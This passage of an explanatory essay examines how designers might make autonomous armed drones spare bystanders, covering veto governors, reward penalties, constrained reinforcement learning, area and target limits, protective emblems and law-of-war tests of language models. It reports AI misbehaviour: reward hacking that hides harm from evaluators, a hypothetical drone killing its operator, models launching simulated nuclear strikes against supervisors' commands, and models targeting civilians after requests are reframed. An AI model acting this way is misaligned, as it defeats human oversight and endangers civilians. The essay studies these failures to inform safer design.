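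Now suppose bystanders are present in 5 of 100 planned attacks and the veto stops all 5. It also stops about 61 of the other 95, so more than nine in ten vetoes are false. The drone's users would notice the failed missions, but they might never learn which vetoes had saved someone. Real detectors can be much worse in bad conditions. One that Taylor and colleagues adjusted for night driving raised dozens of false alarms per image.

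Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false vetoes in this example to about 2%, but the veto would then not protect a child whom the detector finds in only one image. The reduction would also be smaller in practice, because errors in successive images are not independent.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) warns that Arkin's governor could become a "functionality choke", and criticises it for depending on people to adjust it. Those people would have a reason to relax the rule. In Arkin's design, they could lower the certainty required to identify a target, or increase a target's military necessity rating from 1 to 5, which would raise the permitted collateral damage from "none" to "high". The planners of the Hawija strike similarly reworked their plan to get it approved.

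Two authorised people must enter codes to override the governor and allow an attack it has forbidden, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop an attack. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59% of respondents to a survey for the same project thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

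The proposed override has a weakness too, because it reverses the governor's decision instead of setting it directly. Suppose an operator reverses "permit" to stop an attack, and the governor then changes its own decision to "forbid". The override would turn that "forbid" into "permit", unless the software recorded what the operator wanted. A drone without a radio avoids this problem because nobody can override its governor in flight, but its users can still loosen the settings before launch.

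People have weakened safety systems in civilian transport because of false alarms. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard for a detected hazard. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary emergency manoeuvres.

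In August 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. A system on the ground should have alerted air traffic controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the US aviation authority had restricted it around the airport because it produced too many nuisance alarms. Investigators found that without this restriction, the controllers would have had an alert about a minute before the crash.

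## Building the rule into planning and learning

A veto program can only block attacks that other software proposes. If designers build the rule into the software that makes the proposals, the drone can plan around bystanders, for example by waiting until a cyclist has passed. Many robots now learn their behaviour by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. This produces a policy, a function that takes what the robot observes and returns an action. A training program runs the policy through many simulated missions, adds up the reward for each, and adjusts the weights of the policy's neural network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

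The order to spare bystanders influences such a system's policy only through the numbers that the training program uses. Its behaviour towards bystanders therefore depends heavily on how designers turn the order into numbers.

### A penalty for each bystander

The simplest way is to subtract points. Suppose a policy gains 1 point for each fighter it hits and loses 10 for each bystander. If the person in view is a bystander with probability *q*, an attack earns on average

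(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*

and flying on earns nothing. The policy with the highest score therefore attacks whenever *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%, as the cut-off formula for attacks would also give. If it attacks 1,000 people who each have an 8% chance of being bystanders, it hits about 920 fighters and 80 bystanders. It gains 920 points, loses 800, and finishes 120 points ahead, so training reinforces this behaviour.

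As with any weighted objective, the drone will accept more risk to bystanders when the target is more valuable. A bigger penalty for killing them reduces that risk, but designers can't tell from the penalty alone how many bystanders the drone will kill. That also depends on how many doubtful cases it meets, and there are more of them in a village than in a trench. A very large penalty may also produce a policy that never attacks, because flying on always scores zero.

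Rare deaths are hard to learn from. If an average of one attack in 10,000 kills a bystander, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 practice attacks include no such death. The penalty for killing a bystander then has no effect on the policy, however large it is.

### A limit on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. It describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every step brings a reward *r* and a cost *c*. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

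maximise E[sum of γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[sum of γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here E is the average over many missions, *t* counts the steps, and *d* is the limit on cost. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

Discounting understates the harm done by a drone that explodes at the end of its flight. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the flight has 300 steps, a death in the last step counts as only 0.05 of a death. Designers can give costs a separate discount factor, as *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does. With a factor of 0.9999, the same death would count as 0.97.

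The Lagrangian method is a common way to solve the problem. It combines reward and cost in one expression,

average reward − λ × (average cost − *d*)

where λ is a penalty that the training program sets itself. The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ fixed, then measures the average cost and changes λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − *d*), but never below zero

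The number η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose *d* is 0.01 deaths per flight, η is 100 and λ starts at 10. If the policy causes 0.05 deaths per flight, λ rises to 14. If the next version causes 0.03, λ rises to 16, and it keeps rising until the average reaches 0.01. Designers choose how much harm they will accept, and the program finds the penalty that produces it, so they no longer have to guess the right penalty.

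The adjustment also works in the other direction. If the average falls to 0.005, λ falls too, and the policy starts to attack in more doubtful cases. As long as riskier attacks bring more reward, training pushes the harm up to the limit *d*.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. With *d* at 0.01, the policy may make 99 harmless flights and on the hundredth attack a truck despite having recognised a woman standing beside it, because one certain death in 100 flights averages 0.01. A policy that carries a 1% risk of a death on every flight has the same average, but only the first policy kills someone it has recognised as protected by the order.

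### Limits on each attack and on the worst cases

Designers can rule out the attack on the truck by limiting the probability of harm in each attack:

P(the attack harms a bystander, given what the drone has observed) ≤ δ

If δ is 1%, the rule forbids the attack while the woman is beside the truck, even if the 99 flights before it harmed no bystanders. The words "given what the drone has observed" are essential because, if designers apply the 1% to all flights taken together, the rule again allows the policy that kills the woman.

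Limiting the risk of each attack doesn't cap the total harm. A fleet that carries out 10,000 attacks, each with a risk just under 1%, will harm bystanders in about 100 of them. The limit also doesn't account for how many people are hurt, so it would allow an attack with a 0.5% chance of killing 50 people.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses the second gap. It is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For example, an attack might have 1,000 equally likely outcomes. In 990 nobody is hurt, in 8 one bystander dies, and in 2 an ammunition store explodes and kills 40. The table applies three invented limits to this attack.

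| What the rule limits | Value for this attack | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 0.088 | 0.1 | Allowed |
| Probability of any death | 1% | 1% | Allowed |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of outcomes | 8.8 | 2 | Forbidden |

The last limit protects best against disasters but is the hardest to compute, because it depends entirely on the two outcomes involving the ammunition store. If the forecast leaves the store out, the value drops from 8.8 to 0.8 and the limit allows the attack.

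A limit of this kind has worked on a real machine with a much simpler task. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a small wheeled robot that learned in simulation to reach a goal without coming within half a metre of an obstacle. In 500 laboratory trials, it reached the goal 90.0% of the time, down from 98.3% in simulation, while its safety rate stayed at about 99%. This is encouraging because the loss of accuracy led to fewer completed tasks rather than more collisions. However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, and the robot only had to keep away from objects, without telling one kind from another.

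### Breaking the limit during training and after it

A policy that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to learn. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks, including a running robot with a speed limit and a vehicle that had to avoid hazard zones. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly in the environment where it would operate, earned the highest reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. Its theory only bounds how far each update can exceed the limit, so every version of the policy could exceed it.

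Nobody could train an armed drone this way around real people, so training has to take place in simulation. A policy that is safe in simulation may then be unsafe in the real world because the two differ. In one study, As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged robot using domain randomisation, which varies physical properties during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact setting. On both machines, the policies stayed within the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality.

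Their own method, SPiDR, met the limit on both. For each action, it uses several simulators with different settings to predict what will happen next. If the predictions differ, it adds a penalty, which steers the policy away from situations the simulators don't model reliably. The real-world tests were small, with five trials per policy for the car and ten for the robot. With SPiDR, the four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling, while a rival cautious method, on its default settings, succeeded in only about 12%.

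SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a warning, but the simulators won't disagree if they all make the same mistake. For example, if none of them includes people who sleep under awnings, they will all predict that the ground beside the truck is empty.

Tangri and Calliess propose a test that doesn't depend on the quality of the simulation. It requires a policy that is already operating safely, and uses its records to estimate what a new policy would do. Suppose the old policy takes a certain action in 10% of cases in one kind of situation, and the new policy would take it in 20%. The test then gives double weight to the costs that followed that action. From many such records, it calculates an upper bound on the new policy's average cost, and the new policy passes only if that bound is below the limit. In their experiments, the settings kept the chance of ever deploying an unsafe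 policy below 10%, however many updates were made.

The new policies stayed within the limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than those of the other safe methods. But both environments in each task were simulated, and one was deliberately too optimistic. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, which they don't in a war, and it covers only average cost. To use the test, an army would first need an autonomous drone that was already safe and an accurate record of whom that drone had harmed.

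### The incentive not to look

Everything so far assumes that the training program can detect when a bystander has been harmed. If it counts only harmed bystanders whom the drone itself has recognised, it rewards policies that recognise fewer bystanders.

Suppose a drone makes 100 flights against real targets, with one bystander close to the target on 20 of them. One look with the camera finds 12 of the 20 bystanders. A second look finds 4 more, 3 in time to break off and 1 too late. The drone breaks off whenever it finds a bystander in time, and every completed attack hits the target and harms any bystander present. Each target hit scores 1 point, and each bystander harmed subtracts 10.

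| Policy | Targets hit | Bystanders harmed | Harm recorded | Score from recorded harm | Score from actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Looks once | 88 | 8 | 0 | 88 | 8 |
| Looks twice | 85 | 5 | 1 | 75 | 35 |

The policy of looking twice is the worst of the three when judged by recorded harm. It hits the fewest targets and is the only one with a recorded violation, because the drone detected one person too late to turn away. Replacing the penalty with a constraint doesn't help, since a limit of 0.005 recorded violations per flight would rule out this policy but allow the policy of never looking.

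This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and in this example looking away scores well. In 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the same problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, it could earn the reward by switching off its camera.

Real systems have exploited flawed rewards in similar ways. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly while catching fire and crashing into other boats. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so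 that it only appeared to be holding the object. That case is closer to the drone because the hand changed what the evaluators could see. Neither experiment involved weapons, and they show that training can find such loopholes, but not how often it would do so in a drone.

### Rewarding a proper search

In simulation, designers can remove the incentive by counting everyone who is harmed, because the simulator records each person's position. The last column of the table uses this count, and the policy that looks twice ranks first. In a similar arrangement, As and colleagues tested a policy on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The policy received only small greyscale images, while the training program calculated the cost from the pole's exact position and speed. The policy stayed within its cost limit without access to those figures.

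This works only for the people and situations the designers have simulated. If an army keeps training the policy on records of real attacks, the incentive returns, because the records omit the people nobody noticed, as US assessments based on aerial video often did.

Designers could also require a minimum search before every attack. In the example, requiring at least two looks would exclude both of the more dangerous policies. But a drone could meet this requirement without gaining useful information, for instance by taking two almost identical images from too far away. A better rule would specify how much of the blast area the camera must cover and at how many pixels per person. Software can check this without recognising anybody. However, the search takes time and battery power, and the camera cannot see inside houses.

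Another remedy is to charge the policy for people it may have missed. Let *p* be the chance that a bystander is near a target and *s* the share of such bystanders that the search finds. If the search finds nobody, the chance that someone is there anyway is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

In the example, the remaining risk is 20% (*p*) without a look, 9% after one clear look and 5% after two. If these figures count as expected harm, a drone that doesn't look has to assume a higher risk, so searching becomes the way to get an attack approved.

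This seems the soundest of the remedies, but it depends on knowing *p* and *s*. At dusk a detector may miss everyone, and the risk then stays at 20% however often the drone looks. A program that still used the daylight value of *s* would lower its estimate of the risk after every dark image. Designers should therefore set *s* for the current light and weather, which would require tests in each condition.

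### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The events in the best-known story about a drone exploiting its reward never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's report, he described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. In this account, the drone killed the operator when he refused permission. After it was trained to lose points for killing him, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it.

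The story spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a correction to its website on 2 June. Hamilton had told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, saying "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

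The thought experiment illustrates a weakness of penalties. Each penalty covers one harmful act that someone has thought of, and leaves the reward for bypassing the operator in place. The War Zone asked why the designers would have deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible.

The story also depends on an unusual design in which the drone may attack whenever it hears no objection. If the drone needed the operator's approval for each attack, killing him or cutting him off would end all approvals, and the drone would earn no more reward. Designers could remove the incentive by treating silence as a refusal, although jamming would then stop every attack.

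### Rules in words for a language model

Designers can also give a language model the rule as a written instruction. The Russian freelancers who planned to put a small language model on their drones could have done this. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), for example, gives ten rules of engagement for a military checkpoint. They require the system to identify unknown people before it escalates, and to only observe and report if it suspects that noncombatants are present. If someone's intent is ambiguous, the system should only monitor defensively. The operator can't override these rules.

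Such rules are much closer to the original order than a penalty of 10 points is. They can cover cases for which nobody has written a formula, and a lawyer can read them. But words such as "suspected" and "ambiguous" leave the threshold to the model, and only tests can establish whether the model follows the rules.

Models are good at recognising openly unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a test in which eight models received 322 requests to break the laws of war, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98%.

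GPT-4o did much worse when nobody gave it an unlawful order and it had to choose its own actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulations of an air war, 30 for each model. In each simulation, one model made the decisions for six fictional countries over 14 turns. Every turn, each country could send messages and choose up to three of 30 actions, from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five were strikes on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as a power station, and five were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp.

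| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so strikes on civilian targets were a small share of what any model did. These strikes became more common as the war went on. In each of the first four turns, an average of 2.5% of simulations included a strike on a civilian target. In each of the last five, the average was 25%, and 47% for Llama 3.1.

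The models can't have mistaken these targets for military ones. The list of actions stated, for example, that a strike on a refugee camp would cause "extensive civilian harm". The models had instructions to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, but no instruction to obey the laws of war. The simulations therefore measure what models do when nobody has given them the rule. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players took part for comparison.

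An explicit command may not be enough either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

### Tests with newer models

Newer models do well on multiple-choice tests of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models answered between 81% and 95% correctly, and even some small ones came close to 90%. Each question had three options and usually named the subject of the rule, so a model only had to pick the right wording.

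Applying the rules to a situation is harder. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The models had to propose a plan. Some promising plans would have broken the law, for example because of human shields or a hospital next to a military target. Military lawyers wrote checklists for the lawful response, and three language models used them to score the plans.

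| Models | Lawful decisions | Legal constraints mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% |
| Three large open models | 76–82% | 70–78% |
| Three small models | 31–39% | 25–30% |

Models that mentioned more of the constraints also broke fewer of them. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to recognise that a rule applied, rather than because it recognised the rule and ignored it. Firmer instructions to obey the law would therefore not help much if the model fails to account for a hospital. Asking models to reason step by step before deciding did reduce violations.

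Refusals were a poor guide to safe behaviour. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8%, but Claude's decisions were lawful more often. All three models that did the scoring were also among the nine tested, which is a weakness of the test. Developers have since replaced the strongest of the nine, so the best current models may well do better.

The results for small models matter most for a drone without a radio link. These models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects such places. To fit a model into a small computer, engineers often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. When Li, Wang and colleagues reduced the weights of Llama 3.2 3B from 16 bits to 4, its share of lawful decisions fell from 31% to 7.5%. The compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop,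 during which a drone flying at 30 m/s covers about 500 m.

Time pressure can also change what a large model decides. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises and scored escalation on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both. The study concerned threats between states, not civilian targets, but it is a reason to test a model under the time limits it would face in use.

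In the most recent test, in November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite pictures. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half identified targets as soon as they were asked, and nearly all the others did so when the testers presented the request differently. The test covered 14 models from eight developers and did not measure how accurately they would pick targets in the real world, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

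In one exercise, models reported whether there was a person below a drone and then saw an image of the aftermath, with people lying on the ground. Vals AI quotes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noting in its written reasoning that the scene seemed to include casualties. The model then reported a person below and named the next point on the route. Its task was only to report what it saw. If designers divide an attack into such small tasks, a rule against attacking bystanders may never apply to any decision the language model makes.

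## Limiting places and target types instead of recognising people

Every method described so far depends on software that can recognise bystanders. Designers can reduce this dependence by restricting where, when and at what a drone may strike, so that it rarely encounters bystanders. The software then doesn't have to compute H(*a*), the number of bystanders an attack will probably harm. Instead, planners assume before launch that this number is low enough for every attack the restrictions allow, and the drone checks simpler facts, such as its position and the time.

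Such limits also have support outside engineering. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks in its draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). In March, the ICRC (2026) called for limiting these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

### Areas assumed to be empty

To restrict a drone to an area, planners draw a boundary on a map and the software allows attacks only inside it. The drone must estimate its own position and the target's, and both estimates contain errors. If the target's estimated position may be 100 m off and fragments fly 50 m, the software should accept only targets at least 150 m inside the boundary. In a square area 1 km wide, this leaves a square 700 m wide, or 49% of the area. An area 300 m wide would have no room for an attack. Jamming satellite navigation can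 increase the position error, and the drone may also crash before it reaches the area.

The boundary protects people outside it. Anyone inside depends on the planners' belief that no bystanders are there.

The autonomous attack near Bakhmut relied on a limit of this kind. In an account New Scientist published on 10 June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said Ukrainian forces had tested autonomous quadcopters at the front there about two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* describes a drone that flew to the front line, circled for about ten minutes and then entered "terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for human targets and attacked them. Nobody had a radio link to the drone or could watch its video.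 A piloted drone was later used to confirm that the attack had hit "a couple of" soldiers and a truck.

Wilkins describes a single drone, but Tyson's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) both report ten. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy is the original source for all of these accounts.

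If the drones attacked everything they found in the area, as he said, a medic or a surrendering soldier had no protection once the software found him. The only safeguard was the assumption that the chosen area contained only fighters.

Soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded are bystanders too, and a drone is most likely to meet them close to the front, even though planners may well be right that no civilians are left there. Checking the area beforehand doesn't solve this, because one drone may wound a soldier whom a second drone then kills.

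### How the assumption goes out of date

Even an area that was empty of civilians doesn't always stay empty. Residents come back to feed their animals, and families fleeing another village take a new road. Some people may never have left. Let *p* be the probability that the area really was empty when someone last checked it. If civilians then arrive independently, at an average rate of λ per day, and stay, the probability that it is still empty after *t* days is

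*p* × e^(−λ*t*)

Suppose the probability that the area is empty at the start (*p*) is 95%, and one civilian arrives every two days on average (λ = 0.5 per day). The probability that the area is still empty is 93% after an hour, 58% after a day and 3% after a week. The true arrival rate is hard to know and can jump when shelling starts somewhere else. A drone without a radio also can't receive a correction if someone notices new arrivals after launch.

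A time limit reduces *t*, and the drone needs only a clock to follow it. In the example, requiring the attack within an hour of the last check, rather than within a day, raises the minimum probability that the area is empty from 58% to 93%. No time limit can raise it above 95%, because there is a 5% risk that the check itself missed someone, such as an old man living in a cellar.

Planners can instead restrict the hours when a drone may attack, for example by allowing it to strike a depot only at night, after the workers have gone home. This requires knowing the local routine, and the restriction fails if the depot adds a night shift or families start sleeping there.

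Limiting the number of attacks reduces the harm a wrong assumption can cause, though it doesn't make any single attack safer. If planners send ten drones into an area they wrongly believe is empty, all ten may kill civilians before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Lists of protected sites

A drone's software can use a list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools. It compares the coordinates of a proposed attack with the list and blocks the attack if it is too close to a listed site. This works in darkness and smoke, and a small computer can check thousands of entries almost instantly.

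A no-strike list protects only the places on it. It can't include an ambulance on the road, and it may miss a field hospital that moved yesterday or an aid group's office, as in Kabul. Even a complete list of hospitals and schools would not have included the Mosul building where civilians were sheltering.

Listing a hospital correctly does not always protect it. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) note in *A next-generation protective emblem* that attacks have hit medical facilities even after the warring parties had received their coordinates, citing the hospital in Kunduz and the Al-Atareb hospital in Syria. An automatic check could help where a crew lacks the list or doesn't consult it, but it would not stop an army that leaves a hospital off the list on purpose.

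### Target types such as radars and tanks

Designers can also limit what the drone may attack. The ICRC (2022) gives the example of allowing attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use, its location or what someone plans to do with it. A camera can record what an object looks like but often not who is using it, so software can apply this limit more easily than one that depends on an object's use. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC recommended writing this limit into a treaty, together with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

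Limiting a drone to certain types of target works only if they have a signature that only military objects have. A radar is relatively easy to find because it transmits, but airports and civilian ships use radar too. An armoured vehicle's type may not show what the vehicle is used for. Hinck and colleagues show a photograph of two British FV434 vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in the small emblems on the medics' vehicle. Armies also use types such as the Boxer and the M113 both in combat and as ambulances, so a drone that recognises only the type of vehicle may attack an ambulance.

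The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that Hinck and colleagues describe, limits both the area it searches and the type of target it attacks. Its infrared and radar sensors search within a radius of about 150 m, and it attacks without human confirmation. A target must meet two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. On this description, a tractor with a warm engine might qualify on material and temperature alone, although the real settings may be stricter. None of the criteria concerns people near the target.

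### An emblem that machines can read

People could mark what the drone must spare instead of restricting the drone. The red cross already does this for human eyes, but a drone's camera may not make out a painted cross, and a radar sensor can't detect it. Hinck and colleagues therefore propose an emblem that works at several frequencies. The table gives their approximate range for each frequency and adds how long a drone at that range would take to reach the emblem if it flew directly towards it at 30 m/s.

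| Signal | Range | Time left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted sign | About 100 m | 3 seconds | Software may overlook or misread it |
| Infrared | About 100 m | 3 seconds | Other sources of heat interfere |
| Radio tag | Metres to kilometres | Less than a second to half a minute or more | Walls and other radio signals interfere |
| Radar | 1 to 100 km | Half a minute to nearly an hour | Weather and solid objects can weaken it |

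Three seconds is barely enough for a drone that takes one second to recognise the emblem and two to turn away. Using several signals gives the drone an earlier warning and a backup if fog hides the painted sign.

For a hospital or another fixed site, the proposed check has four steps:

1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal that contains its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon receives the signal, works out its own position by satellite navigation, and asks a database whether a protected site is registered at the hospital's position and whether the code is authentic.
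3. It sends a radio signal to a tag at the hospital, a chip that answers with stored data.
4. If the tag answers, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the protected zone.

The code matters because anyone can build a transmitter. Hinck and colleagues suggest digital certificates, which web browsers use to check that a website is genuine. They propose that the ICRC, as a trusted organisation, sign each hospital's certificate with a secret key. A weapon could verify the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. The ICRC could also revoke the certificate of a hospital that misused its emblem.

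A standard certificate is one to two kilobytes, while a simple radio tag holds about one kilobyte, so engineers might have to shorten the certificate. A larger problem is that a drone without a radio link can't consult the database or learn that someone has revoked a certificate. Its operators could load a copy of the database before launch, but the copy would be another list of protected sites, with the same risk of being out of date.

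### Where the emblem would fail

A drone that receives no signal can't tell whether there is no hospital or the signal isn't getting through. Jamming or a power cut could therefore remove a hospital's protection. The drone also needs the right receiver. The AI version of the Molniya, which carries only a camera and a computer, would not detect a radar beacon. Hinck and colleagues want international rules requiring manufacturers to install the equipment and armies to refit or retire older weapons, but they doubt that every manufacturer and government would comply. An army could also program its weapons to ignore the signal.

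A radio emblem that automatically stops attacks would be more tempting to misuse than a painted cross. Misuse would also be harder to document, because nobody can photograph a false radio signal and a drone without a communications link may never report why it turned away. Certificates make the emblem difficult to forge, but they don't prevent an army from storing ammunition beside a hospital that has a genuine certificate.

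Moving people and vehicles are harder to mark than buildings. An ambulance has no fixed position to register, and a medic on foot can't carry a radar transmitter. Hinck and colleagues consider putting radio tags on all portable weapons instead. Anyone without a tag would be treated as protected by default, much as in a design that attacks only what it has positively identified. But manufacturers would have to tag every new weapon, armies would have to tag every old one, and a soldier who removed the tag from his weapon would gain protection. A soldier who surrendered with his rifle beside him would still appear to be armed.

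Most bystanders carry no emblem. For them, Hinck and colleagues propose a "passive" emblem, meaning that software recognises from a person's posture and surroundings that he is wounded, surrendering or uninvolved. This brings back the recognition problem that the emblem was meant to avoid. Giving every civilian a transmitter might avoid that problem, but Hinck and colleagues warn that their proposal already has huge potential for surveillance of soldiers and civilians.

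### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would mark the servers and networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations, so that hackers working for a warring party can recognise them as protected. Research on it began in 2020, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The emblem would not give a drone's camera or radar anything to detect.

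On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem that it had developed with the university ETH Zurich. Testing and refining it will take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, plans to let computers find the emblem through the internet's directory of domain names, according to its *Digital Emblems*. The International Telecommunication Union expects to finish a technical report in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would also have to change the law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol.

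The project is still relevant to drones as a precedent, because it involves the same problem of proving that an emblem is genuine. States have also adapted the emblem to new technology before. In the 1970s they introduced a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, because nobody could see the red cross on the fuselage at night. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people might have feared in 1864 that the red cross would attract attacks on military ambulances, but "the opposite proved true". However, those soldiers could see the emblem and chose to respect it, while a drone will spare whoever sends a signal only if someone has programmed it to.

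### What each restriction protects and what it costs

No one has measured what share of bystanders each restriction would save, but a hypothetical district of 10,000 civilians illustrates how much they differ. In this district, 100 civilians still live in a strip along the front that planners believe is empty. The other 9,900 live in a town, where 400 are in hospitals and schools on the list of protected sites. Of those 400, 200 are in hospitals with a machine-readable emblem.

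| Restriction | Civilians it could protect | Who remains exposed | Military uses it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only in the strip | 9,900 (99%) | Everyone in the strip, including wounded soldiers | All targets in the town and far behind the front |
| Avoid listed sites | 400 (4%) | People at home or in the street | Targets at or near those sites |
| Respect the emblem | 200 (2%) | Everyone without one | Few, unless the enemy misuses it |
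| Attack soon after checking the area | Depends on how many would arrive later | Anyone the check missed | Long searches and waiting for a target |
| Attack only tanks and radars | All 10,000 from being chosen as targets, if identification is correct | Anyone close to a tank or radar | Attacks on soldiers, trucks, buildings and fuel |

The restrictions that could protect the most people also rule out the most attacks. An army can accept a list of off-limits hospitals without changing its plans much. But confining drones to an empty strip of land, or to tanks and radars, excludes many of the attacks it might want autonomous drones for.

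Armies that can accept these limits have good reason to rely on them. The software checks are simple enough to test thoroughly, and they don't require a detector to find a motionless person from 100 m up. People can also assess the area before launch, when they have more time and information than the drone will have in flight. In open sea or uninhabited desert, the assumption that no civilians are nearby may stay true for days. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Gisel stressed that the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, which suggests that it considers strict limits workable for some.

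Critics can reply that a limit on target types doesn't protect the people who are often in or beside a correctly identified target. Vehicles have drivers and passengers, mechanics work on radars, and people queue next to fuel tanks like those the Zaporizhzhia drone was probably looking for.

Combining a target limit with an area limit partly answers this objection. Suppose one tank in ten in the town has a bystander close enough to be harmed in an attack, but only one in 200 in the strip does. Restricting attacks on tanks to the strip would reduce the risk per attack from 10% to 0.5%. The lower figure holds only while the strip stays nearly empty, and tank crews may move into villages because houses give them cover. If they do, a drone that recognises only tanks will follow them anywhere within the permitted area.

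## Testing whether the rule is obeyed

An army could test whether its drone spares bystanders by sending it towards a lawful target with at least one bystander within reach of the explosion. If the drone attacks, it fails the trial. A drone that never attacked anything would pass every trial of this kind, so testers also need trials with nobody near the target, in which the drone fails if it calls off the attack.

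### How many clean trials are enough

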